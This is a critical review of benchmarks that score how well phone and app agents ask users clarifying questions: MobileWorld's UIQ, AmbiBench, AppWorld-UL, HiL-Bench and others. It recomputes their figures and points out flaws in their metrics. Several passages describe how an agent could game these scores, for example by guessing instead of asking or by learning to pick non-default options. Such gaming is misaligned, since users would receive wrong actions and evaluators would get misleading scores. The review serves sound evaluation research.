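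The mismatch matters more for Doubao. Its 32.4% success rate can't be out of 45 tasks, since 14 passes would give 31.1% and 15 would give 33.3%. It does match 12 passes out of 37, and 12 also fits Doubao's overall score of 42 passes out of 201, about 30 of them on GUI-only tasks. If the printed rate omits eight runs that UIQ's denominator includes, the comparable success rate is 12/45, or 26.7%. Part of the gap that Kong and colleagues attribute to bad questions would then come from which tasks they counted. The remaining gap is still large, but two queries on each of the 12 passed tasks would explain it (6/45 = 0.13), as would one query on each and questions on about 47 other tasks.

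### Interaction tasks passed without a question

Kong and colleagues designed the interaction tasks to be impossible to complete without asking a question. Yet Qwen3-VL-32B passed three of them (6.7%) with an average of 0.00 queries. A single query would have given an average of 0.02, so none were recorded. The 235B version passed two tasks, also with no queries. The counter evidently worked for at least one model in the family, since it recorded two queries for the 8B version.

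Similar cases appear elsewhere. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* lists interaction success rates of 2.3% and 4.7% for two versions of UI-Venus. The MobileWorld paper reports no interaction results for UI-Venus because the model has no ask action. The laboratory may have given it one later. But the MobileWorld paper's own overall score for the larger version, 10.4%, corresponds to 21 successful tasks, and its GUI-only score accounts for only 19, which leaves two successes outside the GUI-only tasks.

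These passes are hard to reconcile with the 0% that models scored when they could not ask. The appendix does not list the models in that test, and its other figures cover only GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, so Qwen may not have been included. Even so, it would be odd for a weak model to pass tasks that stronger ones failed. The stronger models may have recognised that something was missing and marked the tasks as infeasible, which MobileWorld allows, while Qwen attempted them anyway. That can work when a task has only a handful of possible results, such as a request to remove "a few events" from a calendar with four entries.

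Only three of the 45 tasks have this problem, and UIQ handles them correctly: all five of the Qwen models' passes score zero. The leaderboard still shows the plain interaction success rate, which counts those passes.

### What UIQ rewards

UIQ strongly favours combining requests. In a demonstration from the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, a user wants recent résumés sent to an HR colleague but leaves out the colleague's email address and the text of the email. An agent that asks for both in one message and sends the email scores 1, while one that asks in two messages and sends the same email scores 0.5. The user supplies the same information in both cases, so a benchmark that counted information requests, as iPrefBench does, would treat the agents alike.

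An agent sometimes has to ask questions separately. For example, it may ask for the address early on and learn only on its tenth screen that the Downloads folder contains two versions of a résumé. To protect its score, it could ask at the start about everything that might matter, including things it could look up. A real user would probably prefer two short questions, each asked when it comes up.

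Guessing can also score as well as asking under this formula. Suppose the agent has already asked for the address and now has to choose between two equally likely résumés. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of scoring 1, for an average of 0.5. If it asks, it passes but scores 1/2 because it has made two queries. If it is 60% sure of one file, guessing averages 0.6 and scores higher than asking, even though it sends the wrong résumé four times in ten. In general, a second query raises the expected score only if it more than doubles the chance of passing.

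Later queries lower the score much less than early ones. The second query lowers it by half a point, the third by a sixth, and the tenth by 1/90. A real user, however, would probably find the tenth interruption more annoying than the second.

A failed task scores zero, however good the question was. If GPT-5 asks for Kevin's address and gets it, but UI-Ins-7B then taps the wrong button and the email isn't sent, the agent scores the same as one that never noticed the address was missing. UIQ therefore depends heavily on how well an agent operates apps. If an agent asked one perfect question on every interaction task and none elsewhere, its UIQ would equal its success rate on the interaction tasks. If it passed only 26.3% of them, which is Doubao's success rate on GUI-only tasks, its UIQ would be 0.26, little more than Claude's. A newer model could also get a higher UIQ than GPT-5 without being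 any better at asking, just by making fewer mistakes after it gets the answer.

Dividing UIQ by the success rate to correct for this creates a new problem, because the ratio ignores failed tasks. Gemini's UIQ is 78% of its success rate, compared with 66% for Claude, 64% for GPT-5 and 40% for Doubao. Gemini ranks first because the ratio leaves out the tasks it failed, which were most of them, including many where it asked nothing.

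On the 156 other tasks, UIQ depends only on whether the agent asked at all. Ten needless questions on one GUI-only task add 1 to the denominator, the same as a single question would, while ten questions spread over ten tasks add 10.

The penalty is also lighter for agents with low scores. If an agent passes one more interaction task after a single query, it can ask needless questions on 1/UIQ other tasks and keep the same score. That is 2.5 tasks for GPT-5, which has a UIQ of 0.40, and nearly eight for Doubao, which has a UIQ of 0.13. An agent with a UIQ of zero can ask questions on every task without lowering its score.

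The penalty also depends on the mix of tasks. Kong and colleagues did not run Doubao on the 40 MCP tasks because it cannot call tools, so it could enlarge its denominator on at most 116 tasks, compared with 156 for GPT-5. A benchmark with equal numbers of interaction tasks and other tasks would halve the score of an agent that asks on every task. MobileWorld cuts that score by 78% because it has more than three other tasks for each interaction task.

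An agent that passed all 45 interaction tasks with one query each, but also asked a question on each of the other 156 tasks, would have a UIQ of 45/201, or 0.22. That is below Claude's 0.25, although Claude passed only 17 interaction tasks. A low score is defensible for an assistant that interrupts its user on every task, but an agent that never asked on the other 156 tasks and passed only ten interaction tasks, with one query each, would also score 0.22.

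## AmbiBench: invalid questions and information recovered

UIQ counts messages regardless of their content. Scoring the content of a question requires a standard for what the agent should have asked. Earlier benchmarks attached a prewritten question to a step in a recorded task and compared the agent's question with it. *AmbiBench* instead uses a language model to check each question against a list of what the user wants.

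### Navi-plus: a reference question at a fixed step

*Navi-plus* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from recordings of people using phone apps and websites. Each recording is a series of screenshots with the person's action at each one. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, picked a step that depended on a detail in the instruction, such as a delivery method. It then removed that detail and wrote a question and answer about it. During the test, the agent sees the recorded screens one at a time and predicts the next action, which can be a question.

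A recording stays the same whatever the agent does, so if the agent asks at step two and the reference question is at step five, strict matching counts the agent's question as an error. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept a question at or before the reference step. They then add the reference question and answer to the agent's history and have the agent predict the affected steps again.

AmbiBench reports precision and F1 for the timing of questions. The recall column below is calculated from those two figures as recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1).

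| Agent | Rule for timing | Precision | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiritSight-Agent-8B | Exact step | 0.463 | 0.454 | 0.445 |
| SpiritSight-Agent-8B | At or before | 0.935 | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Exact step | 0.574 | 0.487 | 0.423 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | At or before | 0.947 | 0.585 | 0.423 |

Both agents missed more than half of the reference questions, although the team had trained them on questions of this kind and concluded that they had learned the skill perfectly. The high precision under the second rule suggests that few questions came too late. Recall is the same under both rules, so the second rule seems to have stopped counting early questions as errors without counting them as extra hits.

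The effect on task success is hard to attribute to the agents' questions. SpiritSight passed 24.2% of tasks with the full instruction, 16.7% with a detail removed, and 23.1% with questions and the second timing rule. On the steps after the reference question, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 70.3%, the same as with the full instruction. But it had asked fewer than half the questions, and the recorded answer was probably in its history whether or not it had asked.

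Cheng and colleagues score the wording only of questions that match the reference on timing, so a missed question doesn't lower the wording score. They use cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two sentences' meaning, and METEOR, which compares their words and gives some credit for synonyms. SpiritSight scored 0.807 on cosine similarity and 0.732 on METEOR, and Qwen scored 0.832 and 0.750. Both agents had trained on questions that DeepSeek-V3 wrote in the same way as the references, so these scores partly measure a shared style.

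Similar wording is weak evidence that a question is good. If the reference is "What is Kevin's email address?", the question "What is Kevin's phone number?" shares most of its words but asks for the wrong fact, while "Where should I send it?" asks for the right fact in entirely different words.

*Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five such measures on questions about text passages. People wrote a second valid question for each passage, and GPT-3.5 wrote statements that reused the reference question's words. The statements averaged 0.40 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, while the new human questions averaged 0.34. The statements scored highest on all five measures, including one that, like cosine similarity, compares representations of meaning.

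### SMAN-Bench: preset questions and answers

*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks with vague instructions, again on recorded phone screens, and each has at least five preset questions with answers. In one task, a request for a MacBook Pro M4 in Midnight with 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage becomes "I want to buy a MacBook". The benchmark treats the model, the memory and storage, and the colour as three gaps, and attaches each to the screen where the agent would make that choice. It rejects questions about what to do next or what a button does.

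The preset lists show how hard it is to anticipate an agent's questions. For "Find information about a movie", the designers wrote eight questions. Two ask about the app and have the same answer, Douban. Another asks what information the user needs, and its answer, a complete summary, does not appear in the full instruction. For a task about ordering a midnight snack, three of the answers mention the same 30-minute limit on delivery, so an agent that asked every question on that list would repeat itself.

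Xu and colleagues compared vague instructions plus answers along the way with full instructions from the start. They ran six models in two agent frameworks, and in every case the agent chose the right next action more often when it started with the vague instruction, by 1.3 to 9.2 percentage points. They suggest that a long instruction distracts the agent from the current screen. This result is about receiving information in small pieces, and it doesn't show that the agents asked good questions.

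The benchmark has no separate score for questions. An agent passes a vague task only if all its actions match the recorded ones, and the best agents, OpenCUA-32B and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 43%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that agents in which one model maps the screen directly to an action struggle to ask questions that match the preset ones. An agent can therefore fail a task because it asked a bad question, asked a good question that the designers had not expected, or tapped the wrong place.

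Timing causes the same problem. To email Kevin, an agent could ask for his address before opening the mail app, or write the subject and message first and ask at the end, and either order works on a real phone. If the reference question comes when the recipient field opens, strict matching rejects both, and the Navi-plus rule accepts only the early one. The reference reflects the order in which one person happened to do the task. But accepting any early question is too lenient, because it gives full credit to an agent that asks before looking in Contacts.

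### The hamburger order at four levels

AmbiBench, published in February 2026, does not prescribe a moment or a wording. Agents work in live apps on Android devices and can ask whenever they like, and a language model judges the dialogue afterwards. The benchmark has 240 tasks in 25 apps. For each task, the designers first list the user's requirements and then write an instruction that includes all or only some of them. In a McDonald's order, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal, a medium Coke Zero, and no ice. The order can appear at four levels of clarity:

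| Level | Instruction | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | States all three requirements and the steps to take in the app | None |
| Standard | States all three requirements without the steps | None |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app." | Drink, ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal." | Meal, drink, ice |

The 108 tasks at the Incomplete and Ambiguous levels are interaction tasks. Comparing results across levels helps show why an agent fails. An agent that fails Detailed tasks has trouble operating the app, but if it passes Standard tasks and fails Incomplete ones, it probably doesn't ask clarifying questions. AutoGLM-9B, which had no ask action, passed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks and none of the Ambiguous ones.

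GPT-5 simulates the user and has the list of requirements. On Detailed and Standard tasks, it refuses to answer any question and tells the agent to decide based on the instruction. On the other tasks, it gives the value the agent asks for, or replies "No Preference" if the list does not cover the subject.

AmbiBench sets every value that an instruction might leave out to something other than the app's default, so that an agent can't succeed by luck when it accepts the default. For example, if the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero.

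This rule has two drawbacks. Real users are often happy with the default, so AmbiBench probably overstates how often an agent needs to ask about such settings. The rule is also predictable. An agent trained on similar tasks could learn to pick whichever option the app has not preselected when a screen offers only two, such as ice or no ice. Adding some tasks in which the user wants the default would expose an agent that does this.

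### Compliance and gain

The judge reads the dialogue and the list of requirements, and marks a question as invalid if it has any of four faults:

- Repetitive: the instruction or an earlier reply already contains the answer.
- Out of scope: the question concerns something outside the list that the agent should decide for itself.
- No options offered: the agent asks the user to choose without saying what the choices are.
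- Trivial confirmation: the agent asks about a routine operation, such as whether to tap a button.

AmbiBench then computes two scores, each averaged over tasks:

- Dialogue Compliance Rate = 1 − (invalid questions / all questions)
- Information Gain Rate = missing facts recovered by valid questions / all missing facts

Each dialogue turn counts as one question here, even if it asks for several pieces of information. The gain rate is a form of question recall. The compliance rate resembles question precision, but a question can avoid all four faults and still recover no information.

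Suppose the user says "Order a hamburger meal" and the agent asks three things:

1. "Would you like a Big Mac meal or a Filet-O-Fish meal?"
2. "Which drink would you like?"
3. "Should I tap Confirm?"

The first question is valid and recovers the meal. A strict judge would mark the second invalid because it offers no options, and the third is invalid because it is a trivial confirmation. Compliance is then 1/3. Gain is also 1/3, because only valid questions count towards it. If the user answers the second question with "a medium Coke Zero", the agent knows two of the three missing facts but gets credit for only one.

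The second question is a borderline case, since most people can name a drink without seeing a menu. An agent also couldn't offer options when asking for Kevin's email address. The paper's own example of this fault is clearer: the agent asks the user which one to select without giving any context.

Whether a question is out of scope depends on how complete the designers' list is. The McDonald's list has no side dish, so a question about fries or salad would get "No Preference" and could count as a fault. But the paper includes sides among the details that a vague request for a burger meal leaves open.

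As the paper describes it, the part of the judge that scores questions doesn't receive the agent's screens. It can detect that the instruction omitted a fact, but not that the fact was on the phone. If Kevin's address were in Contacts and on the list of requirements, an agent that asked for it without looking would get full marks on both measures.

### High compliance with low gain

Four of the seven agents in the study could ask questions. Two of those four are versions of Fairy, a phone-agent system with the same lead author as AmbiBench. In both versions, GPT-4o plans and a second model carries out the plan.

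| Agent | Success, all tasks | Compliance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 21.7% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.0% | 88.9% | 2.4% |
| Fairy with Gemini 3 Flash | 40.4% | 73.7% | 17.7% |
| Fairy with UI-TARS-7B | 29.2% | 68.6% | 6.7% |

AmbiBench describes the agents as "polite but lazy" because they seldom broke the rules when they asked questions but left most of the missing facts unrecovered. A success rate or a query count would not separate rule-following from information recovery. A developer who saw only UI-TARS's compliance might miss its main problem, which was that it asked too few questions.

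The paper also describes a trade-off between recovering facts and compliance, because Fairy recovered more facts but had lower compliance. This is plausible, since an agent that asks more questions has more chances to ask bad ones, but the evidence is weak because Fairy with UI-TARS did worse than UI-TARS alone on both measures.

Unlike UIQ, the gain rate still gives credit when an agent asks well and then fails the task. But it depends partly on the agent's skill with apps. Both versions of Fairy used the same planner, but gain was 17.7% with Gemini carrying out the plan and 6.7% with UI-TARS. One likely reason is that an agent that gets stuck before the drinks menu never gets to ask about the drink.

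All of these agents are now old, and most rely on small models or GPT-4o. The 27B model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* has an ask action and operates phones much better than they do, so its results on AmbiBench could be quite different.

Newer models may follow AmbiBench's rules less often. Many of the questions that Li and colleagues examined, from models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, would count as repetitive or out of scope, which would put compliance far below 87%. However, some of these questions were confirmations that the user had requested, and AmbiBench's definition of a repetitive question makes no exception for those.

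### When there is nothing to divide by

If an agent asks nothing during a task, its compliance on that task is zero divided by zero. The paper does not say how it handles this, and the choice matters a great deal for agents that rarely ask:

- If silence counts as full compliance, an agent that never asks scores 100%.
- If silence counts as zero, the same agent scores 0%, even on tasks where it was right not to ask.
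- If the average leaves out silent tasks, an agent that never asks has no score, and one that asks rarely has a score based on very few tasks.

A compliance score can mean little without this information. The paper says that Qwen3-VL-8B showed "zero willingness to interact", yet its compliance rate is 88.9%. Its gain is above zero, so it must have asked at least one valid question. The rate could come from only nine tasks, if the agent asked one question on each and one of those questions was invalid. It could also come from all 108 interaction tasks, if silence counted as compliance and every question on 12 of the tasks was invalid. In that case, the score would mostly reflect tasks where the agent asked nothing.

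The gain rate has a similar gap. The 132 tasks with complete instructions have no missing facts, so the formula again divides by zero. If the team left those tasks out, Fairy with Gemini recovered an average of 17.7% of the missing facts on each interaction task. If the team scored them as zero, no agent could score above 108/240, or 45%, and Fairy's 17.7% would correspond to 39% on the interaction tasks. Gain would still be low for every agent, but Fairy's would look much better.

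Averaging by task can also hide how many invalid questions an agent asks. If an agent asks one valid question on one task and ten questions on another, nine of them invalid, its compliance is the average of 100% and 10%, or 55%, although only two of its 11 questions (18%) are valid. A benchmark could make the rate interpretable by also reporting the total number of questions and the number of tasks on which the agent asked any.

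### Coverage without efficiency

The gain rate measures how many of the missing facts an agent recovers, and takes no account of how many questions it needs. Three agents could all recover the meal, the drink and the ice preference and score 100%:

| Agent | Questions | Compliance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for all three facts in one message with options | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Asks for each fact in its own message with options | 3 | 100% | 100% |
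| Asks the same three questions and 17 trivial ones | 20 | 15% | 100% |

Compliance reveals the problem with the third agent but can't distinguish between the first two. This avoids UIQ's strong bias toward combining requests, but it also means neither score would reflect whether a user had to answer the phone once or three times during an order.

Gain also treats all missing facts as equally important. An agent that learns the drink and the ice preference but orders the wrong burger has recovered two of three facts, or 67%. An agent that orders the right burger and drink but leaves the ice in gets the same score, although most customers would mind the wrong burger more.

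### The test with questions disabled

To test whether the questions mattered, AmbiBench reran Incomplete tasks that Fairy with Gemini had passed, this time with the ask action disabled. Success fell from 100% to 0%, and the average share of requirements met fell to 23.8%. This is good evidence that Fairy could not pass those tasks without asking, and that the rule of non-default values worked as intended on them.

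The test doesn't measure how much asking helps in general, because every task in it started as a success and the result could only stay the same or fall. Fairy passed 26.2% of all Incomplete tasks, so asking can have added at most 26.2 percentage points to its success rate at that level. The team also doesn't report a second run with asking enabled. Advertisements and layouts change in live apps, so some of the tasks might have failed the second time anyway, though chance alone is unlikely to have made all of them fail.

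A fairer estimate comes from running all the tasks with and without asking, including those the agent fails. *MemU-Bench* (2026) does this for GUI agents on long tasks with missing information. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B passed 13.6% of the tasks without asking and 39.0% when it could ask the user, who gave only rough clues. The gain of 25.4 points includes tasks on which asking did not help. Interaction efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.62, which *MemU-Bench* attributes to the extra steps needed to find the information after each clue.

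### Checking the judge against three experts

The scores also depend on the automated judge. Three experts independently labelled 100 randomly chosen runs. For each run, they marked which requirements the agent had met, which key steps it had taken, and which missing facts it had recovered through valid questions. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1.

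The team compared the judge's labels with its own using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both marked by the number either marked. The index was 0.92 for requirements met and 0.84 for key steps. The judge also identified 96% of the facts the experts considered recovered.

That last figure only partly supports the gain rate. It shows that the judge rarely overlooked a recovered fact, but it does not measure how often the judge credited facts the agent had not recovered. A judge that credited every fact would score 100%. The figure probably also rests on a small number of cases, because agents recovered so few facts.

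The experts did not label the four faults separately, so the compliance rate has no comparable check. A check matters more for this rate than for the gain rate, because people can usually agree on whether a reply contained the drink but may well disagree on whether a question about fries was out of scope.

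## AppWorld-UL: success only if every required question was asked

AmbiBench scores an agent's questions separately from its task success. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi et al., July 2026) combines the two. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and asks every question on a required list. Agents operate nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Spotify and Venmo, through application programming interfaces (APIs), the commands one program uses to operate another. To order a shirt, for example, an agent sends an order command instead of finding and tapping a button on a screen. It also uses a command to message the user.

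The scoring rule would work just as well for GUI agents. It needs a final state that a program can check, a list of facts that only the user has, and a way to match the agent's questions to that list. MobileWorld already has programs that check the phone's final state, and in iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues use a judge to match each item an agent requests to a list of facts that only the user can supply. The scores carry over less well, because a GUI agent can also tap the wrong button or overlook something on the screen that should have prompted a question.

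### Three reasons to consult the user

The 516 tasks are rewritten versions of tasks from AppWorld, an older benchmark whose tasks an agent can complete alone. The team changed the instructions or the data in the apps by hand, at about six hours per change, so that the agent would need the user for one of three reasons:

- An unclear goal: the user wants to email a workout note to Chad, but has one note about a workout plan and another about workout motivation.
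- An impossible goal: the user wants to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist.
- An action that needs approval: the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, and the user wants to hear about it if the amount doesn't match the price. It doesn't, because the brother forgot to mention an item.

Each reason has 102 tasks, from 34 scenarios in three versions each. Another 210 tasks combine two or three reasons. Tasks with an unclear or impossible goal have one required question each, while approval tasks average 1.6 and combined tasks average 2.5. Some of these "questions" are reports. In the forwarding task, the agent only has to tell the user that the address doesn't exist, and the user then supplies the right one.

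The conference website still shows an older *AppWorld-UL* abstract, which gives a best score of 38.2% for GPT-5 and a total of 306 tasks, the number with a single reason.

### How the simulated user recognises a question

Each task stores the user's knowledge as question-answer pairs. In the workout task, the only question is which of the two notes to attach, and the answer is the one about motivation. The simulated user, normally GPT-5.5, is given the pairs, the instruction and the conversation so far. When the agent sends a message, the simulated user first identifies any matching pairs, then paraphrases their stored answers. If no pair matches, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". A program can then use the matches to check whether the agent asked every stored question.

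The agent's wording can differ a lot from that of the stored question. In an example from the simulated user's prompt, the stored question says that only one white T-shirt is available in the right size. The agent writes that the shop doesn't have two and asks how to proceed. The simulated user treats this as a match and lists the other colours it would accept. A wording comparison like the one in Navi-plus could easily have rejected that message.

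Because the same model answers the agent and identifies the matches, one error can both mislead the agent and distort its score. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues read 312 replies and found four (1.3%) that a person with the same knowledge would not have given. They didn't check the matches separately, though a wrong match would usually produce a wrong reply. When each of three models played the user, GPT-5.5's score as the agent ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%. This 5.3-point range is not much smaller than the 6.8-point gap between the two best agents, although some of the range may be ordinary variation between runs.

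### Interactive task completion

AppWorld's original measure, task completion, is the share of tasks in which the final state passes every test. The tests look for all the expected changes and no others. The interactive version adds one more test:

- Interactive task completion = (tasks with the correct final state and every required question asked) / all tasks

In the workout task, there are four possible results:

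| What the agent does | Task completion | Interactive task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which note, sends the right one | Pass | Pass |
| Guesses, sends the right one | Pass | Fail |
| Asks which note, but never sends the email | Fail | Fail |
| Guesses, sends the wrong one | Fail | Fail |

The second row is a lucky success, which the rule does not count. Unlike UIQ, the rule also gives no credit to an agent that asks "Shall I begin?" and then guesses, because that question matches no pair.

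Lucky successes are common enough in AppWorld-UL to matter. When the simulated user withheld all answers, GPT-5.5 still passed 25 of the 102 tasks with unclear goals. It passed all three versions of only one of the 34 scenarios, as one would expect if most of these passes were guesses. In the normal run, it asked the required question on 52 of the 102 tasks and passed 39 of those. If it also guessed correctly on a quarter of the other 50, its plain completion rate would be about 50%, compared with an interactive rate of 38%.

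The same gap appears in other kinds of tests. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask clarifying questions. On AskBench, the agents resolved every required point in 35% of the tasks with missing information and 51% of the tasks with false premises, but they got the final answer right more often than they resolved every point in both sets.

The rule gives no partial credit. If a task has five required questions and the agent asks four, it fails, just as it would if it had asked none.

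### Results

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues tested each model both writing code and calling the apps' functions directly, and most models did better writing code. The table shows four of the six code-writing agents. DeepSeek's completion rate is calculated from its rates on the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Interactive task completion | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 69.4% | 59.9% |
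| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 38.9% | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 65.7% | 65.1% |

For precision, a question counts as needed if it matched a pair. DeepSeek asked slightly more of the required questions than GPT-5.5 but completed far fewer tasks. On tasks with unclear goals, it asked the required question 49 times and passed 26 of those tasks (53%). Claude asked 63 times and passed 51 (81%). DeepSeek therefore failed mainly after it got the answer. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues describe agents that forgot the original requirements after getting a reply, and others that asked several questions at once and mixed up the answers.

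The team also ran GPT-5.5 with the answers withheld and with all the answers in its prompt from the start:

| Tasks | Answers withheld | Normal run | Answers given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Impossible goal | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Approval needed | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

The middle column uses the stricter interactive rule, while the outer columns use plain task completion, since requiring questions makes no sense when the user won't answer or has already answered. The increase from 41.8% to 78.1% can overstate how much GPT-5.5 would gain from having the answers, because a normal run that reaches the right final state without asking every required question counts as a failure. Comparing the outer columns, which differ by 65 points, is fairer.

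Even with the answers, GPT-5.5 did a little worse than on the original AppWorld tasks, where it passed 85.3%. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues think some rewrites made the work itself harder. In one task, they moved the user's liked songs to a separate playlist, which the agent has to find before it can start.

### Why precision is not in the headline score

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues report precision but leave it out of the headline score because it could penalise sensible questions they hadn't thought of. AppWorld tasks often have several good solutions, and a question that one solution doesn't need may be reasonable in another. They consider it impractical to list every reasonable question. A list of necessary questions is much shorter, and they can check it by running a solution program that uses the listed answers.

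This is a good argument against treating every unlisted question as a mistake, as AmbiBench may do with a question about side dishes, but a weaker one for ignoring excess questions altogether. *HiL Bench*, a benchmark for coding agents, instead treats asking too much as just as bad as asking too little.

AppWorld-UL labels some questions "prohibited", but its published rule doesn't penalize agents for asking them. In one task, the user wants a coffee maker for up to $170, and two products qualify. Asking the user to confirm the purchase is prohibited, and the simulated user replies that there was no need to ask. As a compromise, a benchmark could deduct points for questions its designers had marked as needless and ignore any they hadn't listed. This would catch only the needless questions the designers anticipated, but it wouldn't penalize an agent for a good question they had missed.

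AppWorld-UL also reports the number of questions asked minus the number expected. An agent that asks four questions in the workout task scores +3. The median was between 0 and +3 on successful runs, while failed runs ranged from −3 to +4. An agent can score 0 without asking the right questions, for example by asking an irrelevant question instead of the one required. If the count treats each message as one question, an agent that covers two required questions in a single message scores −1 even though it asked everything it needed to.

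### Needless questions cost nothing

Under this rule, an agent that asks the required question and 19 others scores the same as one that asks only the required question. Under UIQ, the first would score 0.05 and the second 1. Asking extra questions may even help an agent, because each one is another chance to match a pair. AppWorld-UL also has few tasks where the agent should ask nothing, whereas most of MobileWorld's tasks have complete instructions.

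Current agents don't seem to exploit this much, since 80% to 91% of their questions on successful runs matched a pair. But Claude had both the highest completion rate and the lowest precision of the six code-writing agents, and the headline score shows only the completion rate. Training a model to maximise interactive task completion would not penalise needless questions, except through any limit on the number of steps.

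Asking more questions didn't reliably bring more success. Some agents in AppWorld-UL asked more than others but completed fewer tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly found that in software tasks, as the number of questions grew, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them.

The rule as published also doesn't specify when the agent must ask. An agent could guess and send Chad the motivation note, then ask which note the user meant, and still pass. The EgoUseBench review counted a reply only if it came before the agent selected the item. Timing matters most for approval tasks, because a question about a purchase is of little use after the order has gone through.

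### When the agent finds the answer another way

Conversely, the rule can fail an agent that didn't need to ask. In one AppWorld-UL task, the user wants to download the ticket for "my flight to Tokyo last weekend", but the flight is actually this weekend. The required question is a report that the agent can't find the email. Suppose an agent searches the whole inbox, finds a single ticket to Tokyo, concludes that the user mixed up the dates, and downloads the ticket. It has put the right file in the right folder, but it fails because it never contacted the user. Some users would want to hear about the mix-up, but a sentence in the agent's final message would be enough.

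The solution programs show that an agent can complete each task by asking, but not that it has to ask. The run with withheld answers is a better test of whether asking is necessary, and GPT-5.5 passed 66 of the 516 tasks in it. Many of these passes were probably guesses, but designers could read the logs to see which ones relied on evidence in the apps. A GUI agent's log also contains every screen it saw, so a benchmark could accept either a question or a visit to a screen that shows the answer, provided the designers knew about that screen in advance.

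A required question can also become unnecessary partway through a run. In one task, the user forgot to invite one coworker to a celebration, and the list has five questions, each about whether a particular person was the one forgotten. The answer is yes for Brian Ritter and no for the other four. If all five are required, an agent that asks about Brian first and stops after getting a yes will fail, even though it could already work out the other four answers.

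### Recall and success

Agents asked 100% of the required questions on successful runs, but only 37% to 40% on failed runs. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation between interaction quality and task success. However, the 100% is probably true by definition. If "successful" means success under the interactive rule, any run with a missing question counts as a failure, so recall on successful runs must be 100%. If it means only that the final state was correct, then no agent ever reached that state without asking every required question, which is hard to believe when GPT-5.5 passed 66 tasks without any answers.

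The difference in precision, 80–91% on successful runs and 40–47% on failed ones, doesn't follow from the rule in the same way. But part of it may come from how the team scores runs with no questions. On the tasks with one required question, every agent's precision was lower than its recall, which is what would happen if such runs counted as zero precision. The low precision on failed runs would then partly reflect agents that asked nothing, not only agents that asked irrelevant questions.

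Even if success weren't defined to require asking, a correlation between the two could have other causes. An agent that can't find the user's notes will fail the workout task, and it will also never discover that there are two notes to ask about. A more careful model may be better at both asking questions and operating apps. Task difficulty can also bias the correlation the other way, making asking look harmful. Li and colleagues found that agents asked more often on tasks that they also failed when the instructions were complete (31% against 26% on tasks that change a site). When the researchers compared runs of the same task, those with a question did better than those without for four models and worse for five.

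An experiment avoids these problems because the researcher decides what changes. When Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to ask a question, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100% on requests in users' own words, but average completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance. This shows that making an agent ask more isn't enough to improve completion. It is only weak evidence about good questions, because few of the questions in the study's main runs concerned anything the user had left out.

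AppWorld-UL also compares runs with the answers withheld and runs with the answers given, and this experiment provides much better evidence than the correlation. Both sets of runs used the same tasks and model, so the 65-point difference shows that GPT-5.5 needed the user's information. It doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 gained by asking, because an agent that has the answers from the start doesn't have to notice that something is missing or ask the user a clear question.

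Huang and colleagues give a more direct estimate of the gain from asking, although no one answered their agents' questions. Whenever an agent asked for information, they replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the fully specified version of the task. Runs without a question kept their actual result, so an agent that never asks gains nothing, however much the missing information would have helped it. By this estimate, answers would mostly help agents finish incomplete work, and would do little to stop them from breaking rules that the instructions had left out or made unclear. The method assumes that one question recovers everything that is missing, so it can overestimate the gain for an agent that asks about only one of several gaps.

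## HiL-Bench: one score for missed and excess questions, used as a training reward

AppWorld-UL's main score ignores excess questions. HiL-Bench, which the AI data company Scale AI published in April 2026, combines missed and excess questions into one score, which its designers also used as a reward to train a model. The benchmark tests agents that write code or query databases, but its metric, like AppWorld-UL's rule, would also work for GUI agents.

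### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, adapted 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks from older benchmarks so that each is missing three to five facts, 1,131 in total. In 42% of these cases, a value is absent. For example, a database question about "quick pit stops" doesn't specify how quick. In 36%, the request has several valid readings, and in 22%, two statements conflict and the agent has to find out which one applies.

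The agent asks questions through the ask_human tool. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of missing facts. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". A message that covers two facts gets only one answer, so agents have no reason to combine requests, whereas under UIQ they do.

The designers rejected any fact that an agent could guess, including common defaults like three retries or port 8080, or find in the files or the database. They kept a task only if at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with all the answers, and the models they tried passed it at most 5% of the time without the ask action, so lucky successes should be rare.

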